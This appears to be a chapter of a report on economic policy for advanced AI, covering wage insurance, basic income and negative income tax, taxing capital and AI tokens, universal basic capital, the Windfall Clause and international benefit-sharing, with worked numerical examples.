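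In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. The objection applies to Anthropic's voluntary 14 days, which it could abandon at any time. It applies less to the proposed law, under which Congress would write the rules and a public agency could overrule Anthropic. OpenAI's leaders published a plan on the same day for shared limits on how capable AI may become, but Parekh observes that it included no government role or means of enforcement.

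## Sharing the gains within a country

Even if AI never causes a catastrophe, most of the income it creates could go to the people who own chips, robots and shares. Governments can redistribute some of that income in many ways, but the right scheme depends on how many people lose their jobs. Support designed for a few thousand displaced clerks may be useless if nobody has a job, and governments may be unable to afford a scheme built for a world without jobs if most people keep working.

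### Help for people who lose a job

Wage insurance covers part of the pay cut when someone has to take a lower-paid job. Ben, the payroll clerk in the earlier example, went from $3,500 a month to $2,600 after nine months out of work. A scheme that covered half the gap would pay him $450 a month, or $6,750 over the remaining 15 months of the two-year period. Ben has a good reason to find work quickly, because he receives nothing until he does. But the payments replace only 15% of the $45,000 he loses, since most of his loss comes from the months without a job.

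AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* calls the evidence for wage insurance promising. Taxpayers normally pay for it, though a government could charge employers or AI companies instead. Wage insurance would not help at all if there were no new jobs to take.

Retraining fails in the same future, but in others its success depends largely on who does the training. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) lists nine groups of policy ideas, sorted by the severity of disruption they are meant for. One idea for almost any future, from Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass, is to pay American employers $10,000 a year to create formal trainee positions, using money that now subsidises higher education. Employers are more likely than colleges to teach the skills employers need, although some would claim the money for training they had already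 planned. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center wants to change tax rules that let American companies deduct the cost of an AI system immediately but restrict deductions for training staff.

For moderate disruption, Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning suggest a fund for displaced workers that starts at about $700 million a year and grows with the number of people who need it. McKinsey forecasts that 11 million Americans will leave declining occupations over a decade. At that rate, 1.1 million a year, the starting budget would provide about $640 per person, so the provision for growth is the most important part of the plan.

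*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) considers taxing workers whose pay rises because of AI and giving the proceeds to those it replaces. The tax rate needed to leave nobody worse off rises as AI improves. Suppose a country has equal numbers of engineers and clerks, all earning $100 a day. If AI raises engineers' pay to $120 and cuts clerks' pay to $90, a tax of about 8% on engineers' pay covers the clerks' loss. If a better AI raises engineers' pay to $150 and cuts clerks' pay to $70, the rate has to be 20%. Once AI can do the engineers' work too, the tax can no longer fund compensation.

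### A guaranteed income

Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose income is below a certain level, and pays less as they earn more. Suppose someone with no income receives $12,000 a year and loses 50 cents of it for every dollar earned. A person who earns $10,000 then receives $7,000, for a total of $17,000, and payments stop once earnings reach $24,000.

A universal basic income, or UBI, pays everyone the same amount, rich or poor. The two schemes can be almost identical. A UBI of $12,000, combined with a 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings, would leave everyone with exactly as much money as the negative income tax does.

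This helps to answer the objection that a UBI costs too much. In the invented country of 10 million people who each earn $30,000, the UBI would cost $120 billion, or 40% of national income. But each person would pay $12,000 in tax and get $12,000 back, so the net cost would be zero. In the same case, the negative income tax would pay out nothing. If a million people then lost all their income, the net cost of either scheme would be $12 billion, or about $1,330 for each person still working. If all 10 million lost their jobs, the net cost would be $120 billion, and there would be no wages left to tax.

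A UBI can reach people faster than a negative income tax. If tax officials calculate the negative income tax from last year's earnings, Ben will get nothing until long after his savings run out. A UBI reaches him the month he loses his job because officials don't need to know that he lost it. Monthly income reports would narrow this gap, but they would mean more paperwork and more mistakes.

Both schemes could discourage work. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this objection in *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026). Growiec and colleagues report that experiments have generally found only small reductions in work, along with better wellbeing. In one of the less favourable results, low-income people in Texas and Illinois who received $1,000 a month for three years worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. People might change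 their behaviour more if they expected the money for life, so the experiments don't settle the question. The objection matters most if AI changes little and employers still need staff. If machines can do every job, the economy loses very little when someone works less.

### A payment that keeps up with the economy

A payment that protects people from poverty in its first year can become almost irrelevant later. Suppose the invented country pays everyone $6,000 a year, and AI then doubles output from $300 billion to $600 billion while capital's share of income rises from 40% to 80%. All figures are adjusted for inflation. How much the payment still helps depends on whether the law fixes its amount or indexes it, which means linking it to something that grows.

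| Rule | Payment before | Payment after | Share of average income after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $6,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 | 10% |
| 20% of output per person | $6,000 | $12,000 | 20% |
| Half of capital income, divided equally | $6,000 | $24,000 | 40% |

Someone who depends on the fixed payment can still buy as much bread as before, and perhaps more if AI makes it cheaper. But land in a city is limited, and everyone else now has more to spend on it, so this person may no longer be able to rent a home there.

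Growiec and colleagues favour linking a UBI to capital income, because it is the part of the economy that grows most when AI replaces work. They expect owners of capital to lobby for a payment that grows more slowly. The payment would also fall in a slump, just as people needed it. A government could avoid sharp cuts by basing the payment on average capital income over the past five years.

### What to tax when wages shrink

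In the economy used earlier to illustrate full automation, output rises from 100 to 217 when AI arrives, while total wages fall from 60 to 2.8. A 30% tax on wages raises 18 before AI arrives and less than 1 afterwards, when even a 100% tax would collect only 2.8. Owners of capital now receive 189, so an extra tax of about nine percentage points on their income would replace the lost revenue.

Growiec and colleagues compare several ways to raise the money, assuming in each case that the government shares the proceeds equally. An equal payment does not by itself narrow the gap in dollars between a rich person and a poor one, so the effect on inequality comes from who pays. They also consider universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. Their long-run results are the same whether AI can do some essential tasks or all of them:

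| Policy | Is ownership more equal? | Is income more equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on capital, including computing hardware and robots | No | Yes |
| Permits to build computing hardware and robots | No | Yes |
| Tax on land or energy | No | Somewhat |
| Tax on consumption | No | Somewhat |
| Tax on AI services | No | No |

The last row is surprising because AI companies have such concentrated ownership. A tax on their services can therefore at first reduce inequality more than a general capital tax. But in the model described earlier, AI's share of income eventually dwindles, leaving little to tax. This result depends on the companies competing. If one company kept its prices high for decades, the tax could remain useful for that long.

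How well consumption taxes work also depends on how far automation has advanced. Korinek and Lockwood (2025) find in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that these taxes could become a main source of revenue once AI displaces workers, because owners of capital still spend money. The taxes would work less well later if AI systems used most of what the economy produces to build more chips and power stations, because consumers don't buy that output. A government would then have to tax the hardware directly.

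Land cannot move abroad, and taxing it does not reduce its supply, but a land tax would raise too little to pay for a generous UBI. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income, according to research cited by Growiec and colleagues, so even a 100% tax on that income would not be enough. AI Futures' Plan A proposes a newer idea, which is to make companies buy a permit before building a robot or adding computing power. Permits would be harder to evade than a tax on later profits, and every citizen would receive a share of the proceeds.

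The strongest practical objection to taxing capital is that it can move abroad. If a company earns $1 billion from customers in a country but reports its profits in a tax haven, a 20% profits tax collects nothing. The legal scholar David Gamage, whose ideas Anthropic summarises, would divide a company's worldwide profits according to where its customers are. If a tenth of a company's sales were in the country and it earned $10 billion worldwide, the same 20% rate would collect $200 million wherever the company had its headquarters. Token taxes are also hard to escape. They are charges on the use of AI models, named after the small pieces of text the models process, and *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes collecting them at the point of sale. A government might therefore begin with a token tax while negotiating the international agreements that a durable capital tax would probably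 need.

Taxes can also slow automation, which may or may not be desirable. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models companies that automate too much because each one ignores the effect of its layoffs on other companies' customers. As an invented example, suppose ten companies sell to the same workers. Replacing one worker saves a company $10,000, but the worker then spends less, which costs each of the ten companies $1,500. The company that replaced the worker is $8,500 better off. If all ten do the same, each saves $10,000 but loses $15,000, leaving it $5,000 worse off.

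A tax of $13,500 for each replaced worker, equal to the harm done to the other nine companies, would stop this. A UBI would not, because the company would still gain $8,500 from the next layoff. Neither would a 20% tax on capital income, which would only reduce the gain to $6,800. Retraining workers and giving them shares would help partly, because they would have more to spend. This ranking differs from Growiec and colleagues' because it is based on excessive automation, not inequality. The case for the tax is weaker if owners spend or invest the money they save by automating, since demand then moves elsewhere instead of disappearing. Officials would also struggle to apply the tax when a company automates by hiring fewer young people instead of laying workers off.

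### Owning a share

Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal for universal basic capital that would require large companies to hand part of their shares to a public fund, which would then give every citizen an equal stake. In the doubled economy above, capital earns $480 billion a year, so a fifth of all capital would bring each person $9,600 a year. This amount would grow with capital income, without the need for a new law.

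A 20% tax on capital income would raise the same sum in theory. But many fast-growing companies reinvest their profits and pay no dividends, leaving little personal income to tax. Shareholders still benefit as the company's value rises. Growiec and colleagues also think owners would have less opportunity to evade universal basic capital than a tax.

Citizens' stakes have to be impossible to sell. In 1992, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many needed cash immediately and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a few buyers acquired much of the country's industry.

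With a public wealth fund, the government keeps the shares and pays out some of the returns. Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway's helps pay for public services. Such a fund has to be enormous to replace wages. The invented country would need $1.5 trillion, five times its original output, to pay everyone $6,000 a year from a fund that could safely spend 4% of its value annually. Norway has about $2 trillion for fewer than six million people, but it had oil revenue to invest.

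A government fund that buys AI shares at the market price does not redistribute much, because the price already reflects the profits investors expect. Buying shares is still useful as insurance, because the fund gains most if AI is more profitable than investors expected, which is when workers are most likely to need help. The insurance works less well if share prices collapse in an ordinary recession, because people then lose jobs and dividends together. A small country could also buy foreign shares to get income from AI companies it cannot tax.

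### Google DeepMind's two assessments

In the Google DeepMind essay *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies by four criteria: agency and democratic empowerment, welfare and resilience, durability across different futures, and feasibility. These criteria can easily conflict. Owning shares might give people more power than receiving a monthly payment, but most governments already know how to send payments.

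*Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax policies across futures that range from mild disruption to a world with almost no human work. It recommends phasing in a "least regret" strategy, which has the same aim as the minimax regret rule described earlier. The strategy centres on a negative income tax, supported by industrial policy (government help for particular industries).

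A negative income tax is a sensible choice when the future is uncertain, because it costs little if most people keep their jobs, and payments rise automatically as wages fall. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) studied a range of economic scenarios for the United States and concluded that policies that work across many of them would be especially valuable.

Growiec and colleagues prefer a UBI because they ask which policies can permanently reduce inequality when capital receives nearly all income. A negative income tax could keep everyone out of poverty while owners of capital became a thousand times richer. It also doesn't determine who pays for it, so the two recommendations are compatible. A government could introduce a negative income tax now and gradually move its funding from wages to capital. If paid work disappeared, everyone without capital would receive the full amount, and the scheme would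 be very close to a UBI.

The paper's conclusions deserve caution because it used several AI agents to evaluate the policies. As with SaferAI's simulated experts, agreement among agents that run on the same model may add little evidence. The scores also can't be checked against records from an economy without work, because there are none. Google has an interest in the result too, since it would pay many of the taxes in question. Economists could test the ranking by scoring a random sample of the policies without seeing the AI's answers, and by repeating the exercise with other companies' models.

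### Support that expands automatically

Like the reserve fund described earlier, other support can expand automatically when a chosen measurement crosses a threshold. For example, a hypothetical law could normally set unemployment benefits at 40% of former pay for six months. Benefits would rise to 60% for 18 months if unemployment among office workers, averaged over three months, was at least two percentage points above its lowest level in the past year.

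The line seems reasonably placed. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), finds that modest progress in AI would raise unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030. In the paper's extreme scenario, described earlier, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%.

Ordinary recessions would cause false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of rapid job losses from AI, and the rule detects 90% of them but also expands support in 10% of other years. About two-thirds of its alarms would be false. If each false alarm costs $2 billion and each correct one prevents $20 billion of harm, the rule still prevents an average of $0.9 billion of harm a year and spends $0.19 billion on false alarms, most of which would go to people who were out of work for other reasons.

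Ignoring recessions to avoid false alarms would be a mistake. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession, so a rule that excluded recessions could miss most of the losses it was meant to detect.

The invented rule does worse on speed. If unemployment among office workers rises from 4% by one point a month, the three-month average reaches 6% in the third month. Officials publish that figure a month later, which is soon enough to extend six-month benefits but too late for the higher payments to help a family with less than two weeks of savings.

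If unemployment instead rises by one point a year, the rule never triggers. After ten years, unemployment would be 14%, but it would never have been two points above its lowest level in the previous year. A similar test failed around 2012, when several American states stopped paying extended unemployment benefits because their unemployment rates, though still high, were no longer rising enough to meet it. A second threshold, set three points above the lowest level of the past ten years, would fix this by expanding support after three years. The law would also need to track employment among people in their early twenties, because unemployment figures can leave out those who stay in education when nobody will hire them.

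Companies and governments might try to manipulate the measurement. A rule based on the number of layoffs that companies blame on AI would be easy to defeat, since they could blame something else. Companies have much less influence over a household survey, but a government can pressure the people who run it. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of America's labour statistics agency after a weak jobs report. A safer law would use several measurements from different sources and leave the calculation to an independent body.

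*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) proposes a trigger of this kind for both taxes and support. The government would add a surcharge on concentrated profits from AI and return the money to workers in exposed jobs, especially those likely to spend it. The surcharge would begin or increase when four signs appeared together: rapid investment in AI, stock market gains going to a few people, wages barely rising as the economy grows, and a falling labour share. Requiring all four would reduce false alarms, but it would also give AI companies more time before they had to pay and let a company block the surcharge by influencing just one measurement.

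### What companies and governments have offered

AI companies made some of the most ambitious proposals of 2026. In April, OpenAI called on governments to shift taxation from wages towards companies and capital gains, including a tax on automated labour (City AM, *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*). Amodei wrote that large and permanent job losses would probably require long-term income support, such as a UBI funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains (Knight, 2026, *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May that a fixed UBI would not be enough alone. He prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of computing capacity.

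If Growiec and colleagues are right, a share of the hardware would be worth much more in the long run than a ration of AI answers, because the hardware remains scarce. Elon Musk goes further than the others and promises a "universal high income" that would make saving unnecessary. Anyone who stopped saving because of that promise would be in serious trouble if it were not kept.

These proposals cost the companies nothing until a legislature acts. Anthropic supports studying taxes on computing or tokens but has not endorsed a particular one. Its support is more credible because, as it acknowledges, such taxes would directly reduce its revenue. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) sets out the costs of a more limited form of support, insuring American workers against disruption from AI.

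Governments have started on a much smaller scale. An American law passed in 2025 provides $1,000 for every citizen born from 2025 to 2028, in an investment account that parents can open and add to from July 2026. This resembles universal basic capital, but if the money grows by 7% a year, it will be worth only about $3,400 when the child turns 18. The law gives today's workers nothing, and richer parents can afford to add more to the accounts. Growiec and colleagues report that no country has permanently adopted a UBI. The Marshall Islands came close in late 2025, when it began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund financed largely by the United States.

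### Who controls the payments

People who live on government payments depend on whoever controls the government, as Kulveit and colleagues warned. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. Relying on the generosity of the rich gives them none. A universal basic income (UBI) gives them only their votes in elections. With a public wealth fund, their government can also influence companies as a shareholder and collect dividends even if those companies move abroad. Universal basic capital gives citizens the shareholder votes and dividends directly.

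In 2016, Alaska's governor halved the annual dividend paid to residents, then about $2,050, to balance the state budget, and politicians have set the amount each year since. Alaskans could vote him out and most had other income, so they could get by despite the cut. In a country where people no longer had jobs, the same decision could leave millions unable to pay rent.

Trammell and Ho also acknowledge that people without work might keep their payments indefinitely, like the pensioners mentioned earlier. A government could just pay a UBI and let people buy shares if they wanted more control. But many people might buy too few, and widespread ownership also protects those who own nothing, because it prevents a small group from controlling everything. This is a good argument for giving people some capital directly as well as cash.

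Legal ownership still depends on courts and police to enforce it. Trammell and Ho therefore consider an extreme version in which citizens could physically switch off some of the machines they own, much as workers can strike. They present the switches mainly to illustrate what secure control would mean, and such switches could also help a terrorist or a foreign army. A more practical protection would be to spread shares widely while workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes, because the machines' owners will have less reason to agree to share them later.

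## Sharing the gains between countries

A government can redistribute only what it can tax, and most of the profits from AI may arise in a few countries. In the earlier example, a country lost half its call-centre exports to AI, and its government lost $800 million a year in tax. The governments of its former clients' countries gained up to $750 million, and no law requires them to pass any of it on.

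*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, uses the term "Compute North" for the countries that have priority access to advanced chips and can decide how to tax them, while other countries have to rent access. Most companies that build the leading models are also in a few rich countries. A token tax would let any government tax the AI used within its borders, but countries that use little AI would collect little. If people and firms in the call-centre country spent $200 million a year on foreign AI, a 20% tax would raise $40 million, a twentieth of what the government lost.

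Disasters cross borders more easily than tax revenue does. An engineered virus would also reach countries that have no AI companies to tax.

### Five arguments for a universal claim

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technologies such as AI. The benefit has to be material, so a free chatbot does not satisfy the claim of a farmer who has no electricity. The paper starts from two contrasting cases. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and the family kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use it free of charge.

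Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from human rights begins with the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which includes a right to share in the benefits of science. If a medicine is the only way to keep people alive, their need can override its owner's right to exclusive control. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that most uses of AI are not yet this necessary. The claim would also end once everyone's basic needs were met. On one common view, the duty falls first on each person's own government and passes to richer countries or AI developers only if that government fails.

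The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. It holds that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if they can do it with little sacrifice. Critics can object that AI is very expensive to develop, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gain. Sharing a model also costs much less than developing it, because letting one more clinic use an existing model takes only some computing power. But if nobody pays more than the cost of that computing power, the developer cannot recover its investment.

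Another argument for sharing the gains is that where a person is born is a matter of luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to deserve this. Some philosophers agree that this is unfair but deny that people who did not cause the unfairness have a duty to correct it. Part of the reason to share technology instead of money is that rich countries are not transferring enough money, so the responsibility may pass to whoever controls the technology.

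The argument from shared knowledge is that AI developers depend on other people's work, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole, publicly funded research, data from all over the world, and the labour of miners, teachers and power workers. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people do not have to pay for benefits they never asked for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers actively collect this knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. A remote fishing village may have contributed nothing, but they argue that the benefits should go to everyone because nobody can measure each person's contribution. The argument from luck is much stronger for the villagers.

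The last argument, from economic justice, is that those who profit from an unjust system have a duty to help put it right. People everywhere live under trade and investment rules they did not choose, and these often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer ones. Philosophers disagree about whether the standards of justice within a country also apply between countries, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present system fails even weaker standards. Reforming the rules would be a more direct remedy than sharing AI, but sharing could help while governments fail to agree on reforms.

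### Who has a prior claim?

Inventors can reply that they deserve the rewards of their work, and the Universal Declaration also protects their material interests. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than other people, and reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits.

Nations can make a similar reply. Many people believe that a government owes more to its own residents than to foreigners, and American taxpayers paid for much of the research behind AI. These reasons could justify giving residents a larger share of the gains, but they do not easily justify giving them everything. If a dollar's value is inversely proportional to the recipient's income (a distributional weight with a power of 1), it does 50 times as much good for someone on $1,000 a year as for someone on $50,000. A government that cared ten times as much about its own residents as about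 foreigners would still do more good by sending that dollar abroad, provided it reached the poorer person.

The arguments do not settle how much people should receive. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to something significant, but a useful free app and a lifelong income could both fit that description. They also accept that ordinary sales may be enough for some technologies if prices don't exclude people, but doubt that markets alone would be enough for transformative AI. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells AI, so it matters that others help decide when sales are enough.

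### A claim based on shared risk

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents a different argument for sharing the benefits of AI with everyone in the world, which is that everyone bears some of the risk from its development. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty that would give every signatory a share of the benefits, partly because countries outside the race may suffer some of the worst damage.

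The earlier comparison of extra years of life with the risk of death also shows how much compensation people might need for the risk. If the disaster did not happen, someone with 40 years left would need about five extra months of life to make up for a 1% risk of death. For a 10% risk, they would need nearly four and a half extra years.

People don't have to be poor to make this claim. Häggström, who lives in Sweden, could make it just as a farmer in Malawi could. But nobody can compensate the people who die, and paying the survivors does not mean they agreed to the gamble. The argument also gives developers as much reason to reduce the risk as to pay for it.

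### What countries could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources for developing them. Those resources include computing power, skills, data and training methods. Sharing computing power has different costs from sharing the other three.

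| Form of sharing | Who gains first | Main cost | Risk of spreading dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Anyone the donor chooses, including the poorest | Tax revenue or company profits | Low |
| Access to models | People with devices, internet and the right skills | Computing power and lower prices | Lower if the company runs the model, higher if anyone can download it |
| Computing power | Local developers | Scarce chips and electricity | High unless the provider can check how people use it |
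| The ability to build AI | Local researchers and companies | Years of training and investment | Low for basic skills, high for the methods behind the strongest models |

A billion dollars could give $1,000 each to a million people. It could instead buy a year of ChatGPT Plus for about 4 million people, at the January 2025 price of $20 a month. Or it could pay to train two or three large language models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives $300 million to $400 million as a possible cost for each model.

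Money is the most flexible of these because people can spend it on whatever they need, but rich countries have a poor record of sending it. In 2023, only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Donors must also decide whether to pay people directly, which bypasses their government, or to pay the government, which may not pass the money on.

Access is cheaper to provide, but it often fails to reach the people with the least. That ChatGPT subscription would cost at least a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. Lower prices would not help the roughly one-third of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*,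 a UN scientific panel found that AI also performs substantially worse in many underrepresented languages. In some of these languages, users can bypass a model's safety protections more easily, so wider access could increase misuse unless companies fix this first.

A cloud company that provides computing power can check for attempts to train dangerous models and cut off the user, which it could not do with chips it had given away. But computing power is of little use without people who know how to use it, and skills are harder to transfer because skilled people can leave. In 2022, reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there. A country that builds its own industry gains the most independence, but Dennis and colleagues warn that more competitors at the frontier could pressure every developer to cut safety testing.

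The safest investments are electricity, internet connections and AI for narrow tasks. An app that recognises crop diseases would be little help to someone designing a virus. The UN panel found documented benefits from specialised AI in health and agriculture. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sharing schemes might be unnecessary, since prices are falling and many capable models are free to download. If so, donors should spend less on subsidising models and more on the electricity and internet connections people need to run them.

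### The Windfall Clause

A Windfall Clause is a company's promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extreme profits it earns from AI. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed it partly because humanity at large will have borne the risks of developing the technology. The full report, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), uses these invented rates as an illustration:

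| Profit as a share of world output | Share of this part of the profit that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes $2 trillion in profit. It gives away nothing from the first $100 billion, $9 billion from the next $900 billion, and $200 billion from the remaining $1 trillion. The total of $209 billion, about a tenth of its profit, would be $26 for everyone on Earth, or about $300 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

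A promise to share windfall profits costs little for a company that is unlikely ever to earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 was about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The promise would cost far more for a company on the verge of such profits, so companies have to sign early. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that companies in their model often gain from joining and rarely want to leave later, though real companies may not behave as the model assumes.

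The clause would raise much less if several companies shared the market. Ten companies that each earned $900 billion would make $9 trillion in total, but each would owe only $8 billion, or $80 billion altogether. A single company that earned $9 trillion would owe about $1.6 trillion. AI could therefore transform the economy while the clause paid out very little. The clause would also miss much of the income if most of the profits went to the owners of chips and robots, as Growiec and colleagues expect, unless those owners had signed too.

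#### Would companies pay?

O'Keefe and colleagues have good answers to the most obvious forms of evasion. If a company moves its profits to a subsidiary abroad, the contract can count the profits of the whole group worldwide. If it sells its AI to a company that has not signed, the sale price counts as profit. If the promise is legally binding, American law would also prevent the company from paying the money to shareholders as dividends first. It is harder to stop a company from reducing its reported profit in other ways, such as raising executives' pay or spending heavily on projects of little value.

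Enforcement also depends on a court being willing to order the largest company in history to send hundreds of billions of dollars abroad. The company's home government might prefer to tax that money and spend it on voters. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but point out that most taxes are not spent on foreigners. They suggest that the clause could excuse a company from some payments if the combined burden of taxes and payments under the clause became too high. This would be fair to the company, but it would let the home government take the foreigners' share by raising taxes.

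OpenAI's cap on investor returns shows that a company can abandon a voluntary limit. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. By January 2025, Dennis and colleagues had reported that it planned to drop the cap to attract investors. It did so that October, and the non-profit received about 26% of the company's shares instead. Those shares may be worth a great deal, but they don't entitle the non-profit to all the profits above a limit.

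#### Who would receive the money?

Even an enforceable clause needs a rule for dividing the money. Splitting the $209 billion equally among the 193 members of the United Nations would give each country about $1.1 billion, or around $100,000 per person in Tuvalu and 75 cents per person in India. Equal payments per person would avoid this disparity but ignore differences in need.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the people who distribute the money to be effective, accountable, publicly supported and acceptable to the companies. These aims can conflict. Companies may be more willing to sign if they can influence the spending, but a chief executive who controlled $209 billion a year would have more influence over poor countries than most governments do. Elected trustees or international organisations would have a better claim to decide, though a global election would be hard to run fairly.

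No AI company appears to have signed a Windfall Clause by late 2026. The Windfall Trust, a successor to the idea, is an organisation designed to hold windfall profits on behalf of all humanity. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a plan to pay a basic income to the poorest people first and raise the minimum over time. The trust could also receive taxes or donated shares, so it could be funded before any company signs a clause.

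### Sharing in return for safety

Leading countries may share AI for selfish reasons. Dennis and colleagues suggest that these countries could offer it to others that accept safety rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body that would give its members access to safe technology on similar terms.

Suppose a country is considering a risky AI programme of its own that would cost $30 billion and have a 10% chance of winning $500 billion. After costs, the programme is worth $20 billion on average. An offer of $25 billion in shared benefits should persuade the country to stay out of the race, but only if it trusts the offer. If it thinks there is an even chance of being paid, the offer is worth $12.5 billion on average, less than the programme, and the country should race.

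Sharing technology could intensify a race. If the leading country hands over technology that doubles the other's chance of winning, racing becomes worth $70 billion. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology has this effect. Money or finished services are therefore safer incentives than training methods, at least between rivals.

Nuclear technology is the best-known precedent. Under the "Atoms for Peace" programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States shared civilian nuclear technology. Under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for help with peaceful uses. This bargain probably slowed the spread of weapons, but civilian help could also be misused. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The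 treaty also left a lasting division between countries that are allowed nuclear weapons and those that are not, which has caused growing resentment.

Agreements on genetic resources work more like a purchase. Under the Nagoya Protocol, countries that provide plants, microbes or other genetic material can expect a share of what others earn from it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes such agreements as deals and contrasts them with the moral case for sharing. But poorer countries usually fail to obtain the resulting benefits, such as products for use in pandemics, according to Wiaterek and Snoeij's *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because its people could not afford the vaccines that foreign companies made from them. This helped bring about an international agreement on sharing vaccines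 four years later.

A country's bargaining power over AI depends on what it can withhold. India has a huge market that AI companies want to enter, and some other countries have minerals or electricity. Rich countries also have reason to want safety rules everywhere, because someone could misuse AI from any country. But a small, poor country with no minerals and no AI programme has little to offer. It would gain the least from deals, although under the moral arguments its people have some of the strongest claims.

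### The problem of dependence

A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on foreign AI is vulnerable if the supplier can switch the AI off. The supplier's government could threaten a shutdown unless the country changed its vote at the United Nations or stopped buying from a rival. Dennis and colleagues add that a powerful country could restrict exports it would otherwise have allowed, then present an exemption as generosity. Wiaterek and Snoeij fear that benefit-sharing will strengthen the United States and China, as other countries have to choose between them.

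A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a terrorist from using it, but it can also coerce a country by threatening to cut off its health ministry. If the ministry downloads the model instead, the company can do neither. One compromise would let suppliers block individual users immediately but require an international panel to approve cutting off a whole country. Recipients could also keep a less powerful model on their own computers for essential services. It would not match the best foreign systems, but it would weaken any threat to withdraw them.

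### What governments and the UN have paid for

By late 2026, international bodies had set up more organisations than funds. The African Development Bank and the United Nations Development Programme have one of the larger plans. In *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, Whitehead (2026) reported in October that the plan will start in five countries and aims to raise $1 billion a year. That target comes to less than a dollar a year for each person in Africa.

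In July, a UN-backed network for developing AI skills opened in Geneva with members from 19 countries and organisations. It plans to offer training and widen access to computing power and data, but Fudan University's announcement, *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), mentions no budget. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has called for a global AI fund. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, governments took note of a voluntary charter on widening access to AI, which does not require them to pay for anything.

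Individual governments have made firmer but fairly small commitments. In 2024, the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million for AI skills and access in developing countries. Its export bank had authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers pay for American AI. China is competing for the same countries. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China's World AI Cooperation Organization began in July 2026 with 29 signatories. This competition could bring poorer countries better offers, as long as they remain free to accept help from both sides.

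In September, developing nations called for a greater role in writing the rules for AI, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). That role would help them secure money as well as influence. Donors who never consult a health minister might well send her a subsidised chatbot, which she would be unlikely to ask for if her clinics had no electricity.
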